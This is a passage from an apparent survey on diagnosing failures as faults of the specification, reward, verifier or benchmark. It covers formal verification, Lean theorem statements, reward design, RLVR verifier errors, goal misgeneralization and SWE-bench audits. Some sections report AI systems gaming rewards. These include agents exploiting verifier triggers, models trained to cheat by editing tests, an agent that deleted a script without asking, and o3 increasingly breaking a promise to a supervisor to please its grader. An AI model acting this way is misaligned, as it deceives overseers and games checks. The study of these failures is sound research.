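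Their larger example concerns a controller that shares a bus, a common data line, between two devices. A simulated controller satisfied its specification, but the designer wanted its START output to stay at 0 for as long as a certain input kept changing, and it didn't. The method is to add the wanted behaviour to the specification as a new requirement. If the extended specification is realizable, the old one was incomplete. If it isn't, the wanted behaviour conflicts with something already in the specification.

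Here it conflicted. The tool removed every requirement that played no part in the problem, about 90% of the 66 formulas, and three remained besides the new one:

- The first device has the bus at the start.
- The bus can change hands only when START is raised.
- The second device may not request the bus forever without getting it.

If the input keeps changing and the second device keeps making requests, START can never rise and ownership of the bus can never change. Several repairs would remove the conflict, but Könighofer and colleagues note that the choice among them depends on the design intent and can't be automated.

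In the experiments, shrinking the specifications in this way removed 85% of the formulas on average, and the tool then always found a fixed sequence of inputs that explained the problem. However, the experiments used deliberately planted errors, and errors that arise naturally may be harder to isolate.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a realizability check on the requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The check found requirements that conflicted with each other. The researchers revised them and repeated the check, since a change to one requirement can create a conflict with another. Their tool, FRET, drops probabilities from requirements, so it treats an event that should usually happen as one that must always happen. It could therefore report conflicts that the original requirements don't have.

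### What AI debugging assistants can do

Bai and colleagues at NVIDIA built FVDebug to find the causes of failed hardware checks. It first turns the counterexample into a graph that links each signal's value to the earlier values that caused it. A language model then looks for suspicious values and must give reasons for and against each suspicion. Later stages assemble competing explanations and propose changes to the design.

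Requiring the model to argue both sides addresses the mistake of treating the system's existing behaviour as the standard of correctness. In one test, a signal was low because the design's code set it low. With an ordinary prompt, the model found that the signal matched the code and reported no bug. When it had to argue both sides, it checked whether the code itself made sense and identified the code as the cause.

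On 38 hardware failures, FVDebug's first proposed repair made the property hold in 71.1% of cases, and at least one of its first five did so in 86.8%. When the researchers gave FVDebug's language model only the trace, the code and the property, the figures were 60.5% and 65.8%. The best explanation for each failure scored an average of 0.956 out of 1 for quality, though the scores came from a language model that compared the explanations with the known answers. On two failures from a larger open-source processor, the average fell to 0.713. These results used o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

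These results are weak evidence about triage, because every one of the 38 benchmark failures came with faulty design code and a known repair to it. A proposed repair counted as a success if the property then held, so a repair that damaged a sound design to satisfy a wrong property would also have counted. In one printed report, FVDebug's analysis included the possibility that the property lacked an assumption about its inputs, but the suggested repair still changed the design, with a stated confidence of 90%.

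The two proprietary cases are therefore more informative. In both, the fault was in the verification setup. In one case it was the unconstrained queue, and in the other a counter in the test code left out one of the paths by which data entered the chip. FVDebug found each cause in about four to six minutes, and an expert agreed with its diagnosis. Two selected cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that FVDebug can trace a failure to the verification setup.

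Another assistant, *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), makes part of the triage explicit. It works with Verus, a tool that proves programs correct using invariants, statements that must hold on every pass through a loop. When a proof fails, a language model constructs a small counterexample and judges whether the program could reach it. If it could, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, the invariant is too weak to exclude an impossible state and needs strengthening.

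For failed invariants, EXVERUS supplements the language model by putting the counterexample's values into a copy of the loop and having Verus confirm that they cause the reported error. It solved on average 38% more tasks than the best earlier system, at about four cents a task. The 38% figure counts finished proofs, so it measures the correctness of the triage only indirectly. EXVERUS also keeps the program's specification fixed and changes only the intermediate statements.

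Research on locating faults usually makes a similar choice and assumes that the specification is correct. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization*, found that methods based on counterexamples ranked the faulty lines of a program much better than a method based on suspicious program states. They acknowledge that specification errors are common, but they excluded them and treated every failed verification as a fault in the program, so that each test would have a known right answer. An engineer who uses such a tool needs to rule out a specification error first, because if only the specification is wrong, the tool will rank correct lines as likely faults.

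### Requirements for aircraft and engines

The ten Lockheed Martin challenge problems are industrial designs with requirements in plain English. Mavridou and colleagues translated the requirements into temporal logic and checked the designs against them. They found ambiguous requirements, undefined parts in the designs and small bugs in the checkers, any of which could cause a check to fail.

One requirement concerns an autopilot mode called roll hold. If the aircraft's roll angle is greater than 30 degrees when the mode is engaged, the autopilot must set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. This sounds clear, but the researchers needed three versions:

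| Version | When the reference must be 30 degrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | At the step where "the angle is over 30 and the mode is engaged" becomes true |
| 2 | At every step where that statement is true |
| 3 | At the step where the mode begins, if the angle is over 30 then |

They rejected version 1 after trying it in a simulator. The condition held for two steps in a row and the autopilot responded correctly only at the first, but the formula was still true. They wanted the response at both steps, so they wrote version 2. They then noticed that the English text refers to the moment of engagement, so they wrote version 3. That version again requires the response at a single step, which they had disliked in version 1, so their idea of what they wanted had changed as they worked.

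The versions can give different results for a correct autopilot. Suppose the aircraft enters roll hold at 20 degrees and a gust then tilts it to 35 degrees. If the engagement variable stays true while the mode is on, the first two versions require a reference of 30 degrees at that point, so an autopilot that keeps its original reference fails. That autopilot satisfies the English requirement, because the angle was below 30 degrees when the mode began, but it passes only under version 3.

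*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases in which engineers know that a requirement is wrong but not how to repair it. In its main example, a car's engine speed must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute (rpm) while throttle and brake are within their normal ranges. A simulated run reaches 4,660 rpm after about six seconds and 4,765 rpm a third of a second later.

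Babikian and colleagues give two possible repairs. One raises the limit to 4,800 rpm. The other keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has been almost fully open for 2.56 seconds, so the requirement holds vacuously at the time when the engine exceeded the limit. Both repaired requirements count as correct because the method defines correctness as agreement with the recorded runs. A limit of 46,500 rpm would also count as correct, so they add further criteria, including that a requirement should remain informative.

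The recorded run cannot establish that 4,765 rpm is safe for the engine. The method uses the system's behaviour to judge its requirements, which reverses Zheng and Zhang's ranking of sources. This is reasonable only if, as Babikian and colleagues assume, someone who understands the engine has already approved the behaviour.

### Image classifiers that should have changed their answer

Properties for image classifiers have a well-known flaw of the opposite kind, which is that a system can pass when it should fail. A common property requires the classifier to give an image x the same label as every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small distance. This distance measures differences in pixel values, but people care about what the picture shows.

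Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered images within limits where some classifiers provably keep the same answer. Human labellers saw a different class in the altered images, but the classifiers gave the old answer, as the property required. These answers were wrong even though the proofs were valid. A model checker could never report them as counterexamples, because they satisfy the property, so finding the errors required a comparison with human judgement.

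### False statements in formal mathematics

Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The formal statement is the specification. Someone has to translate it from ordinary mathematical prose, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement proves the wrong thing. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists typical errors in one widely used collection of formal statements, such as omitted conditions, extra assumptions that make the problem easier, missing brackets, and a claim about all real numbers that became a claim about non-negative ones.

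AI provers have become good at exposing such errors. The clearest evidence that a statement is wrong is a proof of its negation. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a problem about four prime numbers below 100 whose formal conclusion listed 6 and 9 among the possible values of a prime. The prover identified the statement as false and proved its negation instead. The problem came from a collection in which AI models had translated 19.7% of the statements.

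An unexpectedly easy proof is another warning that the formal statement may be wrong. An AI prover called Aristotle solved problem 124 in a public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the prover found a trivial proof. AI systems also found a missing hypothesis in problem 56. In problem 480, the statement required m ≠ 0 when it should have required n ≠ 0.

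Repeated failure to prove a statement is harder to interpret than a counterexample, because the statement may be true but difficult to prove. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalised part of the theory of machine learning, an AI agent kept failing to prove three statements that turned out to be false. It proposed ever larger rewrites of the surrounding work, and a person eventually constructed counterexamples. One statement used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve, which works if the curve falls from the rectangle's height but can fail if it rises. For example, if the curve is f(x) = x and the rectangle takes its height from the curve at x = 0, the rectangle has zero area, while the area under the curve to the right of that point is positive. The researchers recommend that people review statements before any proof attempt and check them again when an agent remains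 stuck.

Errors can be rare in a carefully built collection. *AuXSpec* (2026) specifies each programming problem in two forms, a logical statement and a runnable version, and the researchers tried to prove that the two always agree. These attempts exposed errors in 31 problems (1.0%), 26 of them through an input on which the two forms disagreed. The logical statement needed a change in 19 problems and the runnable version in 10. Because neither form could serve as the standard for the other, the researchers made the smallest change that agreed with the English description.

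Other collections have far more errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed the results. AI models then audited each file and found mistakes in 11 translations. Seven other theorems were false as printed because the published papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. Even a perfect translation of those seven would have been false, because the error was in the text that the translators used as evidence of intent.

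### SaltBench: blind triage of failed proofs

Most of these cases are individual discoveries. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), which measures how different instructions affect coding agents, sorted a whole set of failures by cause, so it allows a rough estimate of how often the specification is the cause. An earlier stage of the project used CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean. An agent read an English description of a program and wrote a formal specification for it. It then saw a human-written specification and had to prove the two equivalent.

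Hickey drew 15 problems from a set of 161, excluding the 80 whose specifications an earlier paper had flagged. Claude Sonnet 5 proved 8 of the 15 under each of three sets of instructions. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, proved 10 under two of them and 9 under the third. Taken at face value, these results mean that the instructions made almost no difference and that the agents failed at least a third of the problems.

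Hickey then had the failures sorted blind. The judgement rested only on the two specifications and the attempted proof, with no information about which model or instructions had produced them. Of 31 failed attempts, 30 were suitable. The verdicts look different when one counts problems, because the 30 attempts covered only eight:

| Verdict | Failed attempts | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The human specification was looser than the agent's | 17 | 4 |
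| The agent's specification was wrong | 5 | 1 |
| The two were equivalent, but the proof was hard | 8 | 3 |

All attempts on the same problem received the same verdict, so the sample is better counted as eight problems than as individual attempts. The human specification was the looser one in four of the eight.

In three of those four problems, the human specification applied only to certain inputs, such as lists with at least one element, while the agent's specification covered every input. Two such specifications can never be equivalent, so no proof was possible. In the fourth, the human specification fixed which prime numbers a list had to contain but not their order or how often each could appear, so a program that returned every prime twice would have passed.

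A looser specification isn't always wrong. It may leave out empty lists deliberately because no sensible program will receive one. In that case the fault is in requiring equivalence, which fails an agent for writing a more thorough specification than the human did. Three of six attempts on one of the four problems succeeded. Since those agents proved equivalence, their specifications must have had the same gap as the human one.

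All five failures that Hickey attributes to the agent came from one problem, which asks how often one piece of text occurs in another. The agents' specifications contradicted one of the benchmark's tests, but so did the human specification. In the version of Lean that Hickey used, the human specification failed to recognise genuine occurrences, so it required the answer 0 where the test required 3. Hickey had a computer-checked proof that no program could satisfy both that specification and the test. Of the six verdicts, the one that fits this case is "both", which Hickey's categories did not include. An earlier screening had passed the problem because it tested only whether Lean could read the statement, not whether any program could satisfy it.

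The tools that checked the proofs also had faults. The one attempt left out of the triage had a complete proof, but it failed because a filter rejected it over a single line. In an audit of CLEVER's own checker, Hickey replaced the theorem with the trivial statement "True", and the checker accepted all 15 results. Hickey's checker compares each statement with the original and would have detected the substitution.

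As a fix, Hickey proposes dropping the contradictory problem and replacing equivalence with two weaker requirements. The agent's specification must imply the human one, and a known correct program must satisfy the agent's specification. The first requirement allows the agent's specification to be stricter than the human one. The second is needed because a contradiction implies everything, so without it an agent could pass by writing a specification that no program satisfies.

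## Reward functions: telling a wrong reward from a wrong learner

A formula about deletions is either true or false of a run, whereas a reward function gives each run a number. When a trained agent behaves badly, its designers can therefore calculate the reward for the behaviour they wanted and compare it with the reward for what the agent did.

### Comparing two returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and a reward function R scores each one. The return of a run τ is the sum of its scores:

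G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its average return. To diagnose bad behaviour, the designers compute the return of the run they observed and of a run that shows the intended behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest making the second run from the first with the smallest change that removes the bad behaviour, so that little else can account for the difference between the two returns.

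| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The observed run earns more | The reward is wrong |
| The intended run earns more | Training or exploration failed |
| Both earn the same, though people clearly prefer one | The reward leaves out something people care about |
| Both earn the same in training and differ only in new situations | The reward left the goal underdetermined |

Suppose each target in a boat race is worth 10 points. A full lap hits 8 targets and ends the run, so it scores 80. Three of the targets reappear after a few seconds, and a boat that circles them 50 times scores 3 × 10 × 50 = 1,500. If the trained boat circles, the reward is wrong, and further training would only make the boat circle more efficiently.

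Now suppose each target gives a reward only once. Circling earns 30 and a lap earns 80, so a boat that still circles has failed to learn. Perhaps it never explored far enough to find the other targets.

A boat may circle even when the reward is right, because it earns the 80 for the lap only if it can finish. Suppose it finishes with probability p and otherwise sinks after one target, earning 10. Attempting the lap then earns 80p + 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 30 from circling only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, circling is the best this boat can do, and the way to fix it is to improve its skill while leaving the reward unchanged.

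Discounting can also change which behavior earns more reward. Many learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. Suppose the three nearby targets come at steps 10, 20 and 30, and the lap's eight targets come every 100 steps, from step 100 to step 800. With γ = 0.99, circling earns 24.6 and the lap earns 5.8. Without discounting, they earn 30 and 80. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their calculations because they treat it as part of the learning method rather than the task. On that view, the designer should change γ and keep the reward.

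The developer whose agent deleted its own script can make the same comparison with the reward from the agent's training. Suppose that reward was 1 point for a finished task, and no user was there to answer questions. An agent that waited for confirmation would have received 0, and one that deleted the file without asking would have received 1. More training with this reward would reinforce the deletion.

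### The real boat race

The example simplifies the CoastRunners case from 2016, in which an agent circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's researchers had used the game's score as the reward rather than writing their own.

The agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way, so the reward was wrong. This comparison is better evidence than the agent's 20 percent lead over human players, who might have played badly.

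Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping helps an agent that would otherwise have to finish a race by luck before it received any reward. But it can change which behaviour gets the most reward, unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it adds reward when some measure of progress rises and subtracts the same amount when that measure falls. Without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting point then gets no net reward from shaping, however many circles it makes.

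OpenAI's researchers proposed other remedies, including learning from human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. They also suggested training an agent on many racing games so that it learns what they have in common. But they warned that if most of those games penalise driving off the road only slightly, the agent may treat it as a minor fault in a setting where it matters a great deal.

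### Checking a reward before training

Designers can compare the returns of two runs without a trained agent, because they can write down both runs themselves. Knox and colleagues did this for research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, looked closely at 10, and could estimate the necessary returns for 9. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which the car stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but 7 of the 9 reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

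The remaining two passed, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each reward function would tolerate. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, a parked car earns 0, and a crash halfway earns −50 (50 for progress minus a penalty of 100). If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. Driving has the higher expected reward whenever the car completes more than one trip in three. At the break-even point, the car crashes once every 10 km on average. To move that point to one crash per 100,000 km, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000 instead of 100, which few people would guess from looking at the reward function.

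A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers would still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards make little sense.

Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a beginner to stay parked forever. To avoid this, they would start training from a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer keeps a fixed statement of how much a crash matters, separate from whatever helps the agent learn.

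At least 13 of the 19 publications used reward functions that encouraged habits usually associated with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The researchers examined 8 of these 13 publications closely, and only 3 of the 8 reported the return that their trained cars achieved. Without the return, a reader often can't tell whether a car that crashed failed to optimise the reward or optimised a bad one.

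Comparing a crash with a parked car is easy because people agree on which is better. Some of Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks take much more work, such as looking for bad behaviour that the reward accidentally encourages. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this search impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving, and suggests starting from programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios.

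### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

Knox and colleagues asked designers how they had arrived at their reward functions for driving. All eight who answered had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward, repeating this until the agent drove acceptably. This probably removes the most blatant loopholes, but it also makes it harder to tell a wrong reward from a wrong learner. If an agent fails because of a poor learning algorithm, the designer may change the reward until the agent performs acceptably with that algorithm.

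*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a reward's success depends on the learner. It used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

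Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 5,196 of them with one learning algorithm, ranked them by how well the trained agents did at the actual task, then changed a setting such as γ and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each result was an average of only ten training runs, so some of the disagreement may be noise. But one of the largest differences remained in 1,000 further runs. Agents that received a reward of 0.1 when neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise, did several times better with γ = 0.8 than with γ = 0.99, so a designer who started with 0.99 would probably have blamed the reward rather than γ.

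The researchers then gave the same task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning. Because the grid is so small, they could compute the best possible behaviour under each person's reward and so test the reward separately from the learner. If that behaviour doesn't solve the task, the reward is wrong, whichever algorithm is used. Although the task involved only four numbers, 83% of the final rewards were right by this standard when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

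Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed. One participant's reward function gave a reward of 0.3 for every step at which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and a penalty of 1 for every step at which it was both. Each number looks reasonable, but an agent that stands by the water and drinks forever keeps collecting the 0.3 and avoids a thirsty walk back from the food. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

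Many also abandoned a better reward for a worse one. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient because each earlier reward had three chances to do better. Still, some differences were very large. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, while the final choice scored 1,031.

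Knox and colleagues would let designers revise the true reward after watching an agent only if the agent's behavior changed their view of what counts as success, not just because the agent failed to learn. Designers can tune a separate shaping reward freely.

### Automatic verifiers as rewards

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers can be checked by a program called a verifier. The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Some verifiers compare the answer with a reference, some run the model's code against tests, and some are language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors.

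Programs that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Language models used as verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though there are exceptions.

Let ρ⁻ be the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects, and ρ⁺ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

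J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected (ρ⁻) | Wrong answers accepted (ρ⁺) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics problems | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model, same set of problems | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model, on a set with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

J is the return comparison for an average answer. While J is positive, correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones, and random errors in the reward mostly just slow training. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which reduced J to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, J is 0, and the model learned nothing. The error rate at which training fails varies by model,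 and another model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed.

An average can hide a behaviour that always fools the verifier. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the verifier accept any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Models can also exploit faults that nobody planted. One model trained against a language-model judge ended up giving the same stock phrase in 94% of its outputs. Such a phrase earns full marks without an answer, so the return comparison is as clear as it is for the circling boat.

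False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. A model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.82% on its tests, and repairing the false rejections raised the score to 54.46%. A model can also learn to avoid rejection. One began to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected its English answers. Gupta and Joshi's evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few trained large models.

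The training record alone may not reveal any of this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that developers cannot, in general, detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during training. Developers therefore need to audit correctness separately, just as a designer has to know that the boat should finish the race before comparing returns. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward. They also recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because the outputs change.

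A wrong reward can also come from a verifier that works properly. In medicine, a judge model may score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the judge was strong and its errors did not grow during training. Other judges, who did not see the rubric, nevertheless preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge would not have helped, because the rubric itself was wrong. (Graders in safety tests make errors as well, but there they distort the verdict on a model and not its training.)

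### When the reward was right in every training run

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

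The reward is given only for reaching the coin. But on every training level, an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that just runs right both earn 10, so training on this reward doesn't separate the two behaviours. If the coin is in the middle of a level, going to it earns 10 and running past it earns 0. The intended behaviour then clearly earns more, but the agent has already finished training.

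Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment, and its trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A comparison agent that did not seek the coin still got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from looking for the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use the term only for cases in which the agent could have achieved the intended goal but competently pursues another. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, even though it could observe that it kept losing points. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got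 stuck, which is an ordinary failure of ability.

Researchers disagree about whether the specification is at fault in such cases. They often call a bad objective "outer misalignment" and a learned goal that departs from a good objective "inner misalignment". Shah and colleagues consider CoinRun's specification correct because the training feedback was correct. John Wentworth, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that an objective is good only if every system that does well in training also does well in use. An agent that just runs right does well in training and badly afterwards, so by his definition the objective and its training levels were at fault.

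A commenter objects that no training environment matches the real world exactly, so under Wentworth's definition almost every failure in use would be a fault of the objective. Wentworth answers that training has to be robust to the changes people care about, not identical to the world, and he later attributes much of the disagreement to definitions. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, prefers to ask whether the main cause was wrong rewards in training or the learner's own tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Chris Leong, in *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, suggests deciding beforehand which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process.

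Choosing the right repair matters more than what the fault is called. Rewriting CoinRun's reward function would not have helped, because it already rewarded the agent for reaching the coin wherever it was, and rewards on levels that never came up in training can't affect the agent. Changing the levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it.

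In CoinRun, the reward is a program, so anyone can check what it would return on a new level. Often, though, nobody has decided what should be rewarded in a new situation. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether its designers cared about shape or colour, and if they never considered the question, the right verdict is that the specification is ambiguous. The same problem arises when people provide the rewards, because they may not know how they would have judged a situation they were never shown.

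### What the grader wants and what users want

A language model in training could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals get the same reward, as do reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin is easy, but separating the language model's two possible goals is harder, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave as it thinks the testers would like.

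In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change the model's beliefs instead. They train the model further on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what different parties prefer. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences.

It isn't enough to teach the model that the grader likes one style of code. If the model then adopts that style, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers saw such inferences in early trials. They therefore train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. In one, the grader G prefers style f and another party D, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the alternative ¬f. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure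 is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, in a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader on coding style as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

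They then switched from style to honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Testing the late version while it believed that graders reward honesty would have made it look much more trustworthy than the early one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

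To see whether the method measures what it should, the researchers tested it on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models with a reward that led them to cheat by editing the tests for their code. The average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had independently judged that this second model had a weaker tendency to cheat than the first.

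The check was less successful for a model that the researchers had trained to please users. On short programming tasks, the method correctly found that the model favoured users, but in three other settings the model appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to how they trained the model. Whether or not they are right, a change between two versions of a model is better evidence than the size of the difference in one version. The o3 results also come from a single training run. A small difference could mean that the documents had failed to convince the model.

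A developer who traces bad behaviour to a faulty reward would normally correct the reward and retrain the model. If the model is mainly pursuing the grader's approval, retraining may correct its behaviour wherever it expects a grader to reward the right thing, but leave the developer with little idea of what it will do elsewhere.

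## Behavioural tests: auditing the task, the grader and the rules before judging the model

A behavioural test has more parts that can be wrong than a formula or a reward function does. Testers write a task, build an environment, set rules for acceptable behaviour and choose a grader. A fault in any of these can make good work fail, so testers should check all of them before judging the model.

### Four checks

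1. Can the model do the task as stated?
2. Does the grader accept every correct answer and reject wrong ones?
3. Does the environment work?
4. Do the rules agree with each other?

The order saves effort. If nobody can do the task, for example, there is no correct answer with which to try out the grader.

For the agent that deleted its own script, the second check would be to give the grader two runs with known answers, one where the user confirmed the deletion and one where the agent deleted the user's work without asking.

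Most defects leave some trace in the results:

| Defect | How it shows in the results | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The task omits something the grader requires | Many strong models fail the same item | Ask someone to solve it from the instructions alone |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Strong models agree on a "wrong" answer, or two graders disagree | Submit correct answers that differ from the reference answer |
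| The grader accepts wrong answers | It looks like success | Submit wrong answers and review a sample of passes |
| The environment is broken | Correct work fails on a crash, a missing file or an import error | Run the reference answer |
| The rules conflict | Models split between two defensible responses | Compare the rules with each other and with the reference answer |

These signs justify a closer look but don't prove a defect. An item that every model fails may simply be hard, and an import error can have more than one cause.

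### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented audits concern SWE-bench, a test of whether AI models can fix problems in real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a problem and the code as it was at the time, and has to change the code to fix it. The grader then runs tests, hidden from the model, that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. Some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and others must continue to pass.

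Developers write such tests to check one particular solution, often after a discussion the model can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. A model that made the setting work would have failed, because the test required a warning that the setting was going out of use, in the exact words the developers later settled on.

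OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers examined each problem, and a severe objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This excluded 68.3% of them, probably including some sound ones, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults survived even this screening. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers audited the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

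| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of implementation that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagrams show the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The developers' solution added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. A model can solve the problem without adding that function, but then the tests stop with an import error before checking anything. Someone who saw only the error message might blame the environment.

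One task drawn from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. SymPy's developers had fixed three bugs in one function with a single change. The task describes only one of those bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described in the task and failed the tests for the other two.

Running the developers' own solution would not have exposed either fault, because that solution passes. Running it is a good check of the environment but a poor check of whether the grader accepts other correct answers.

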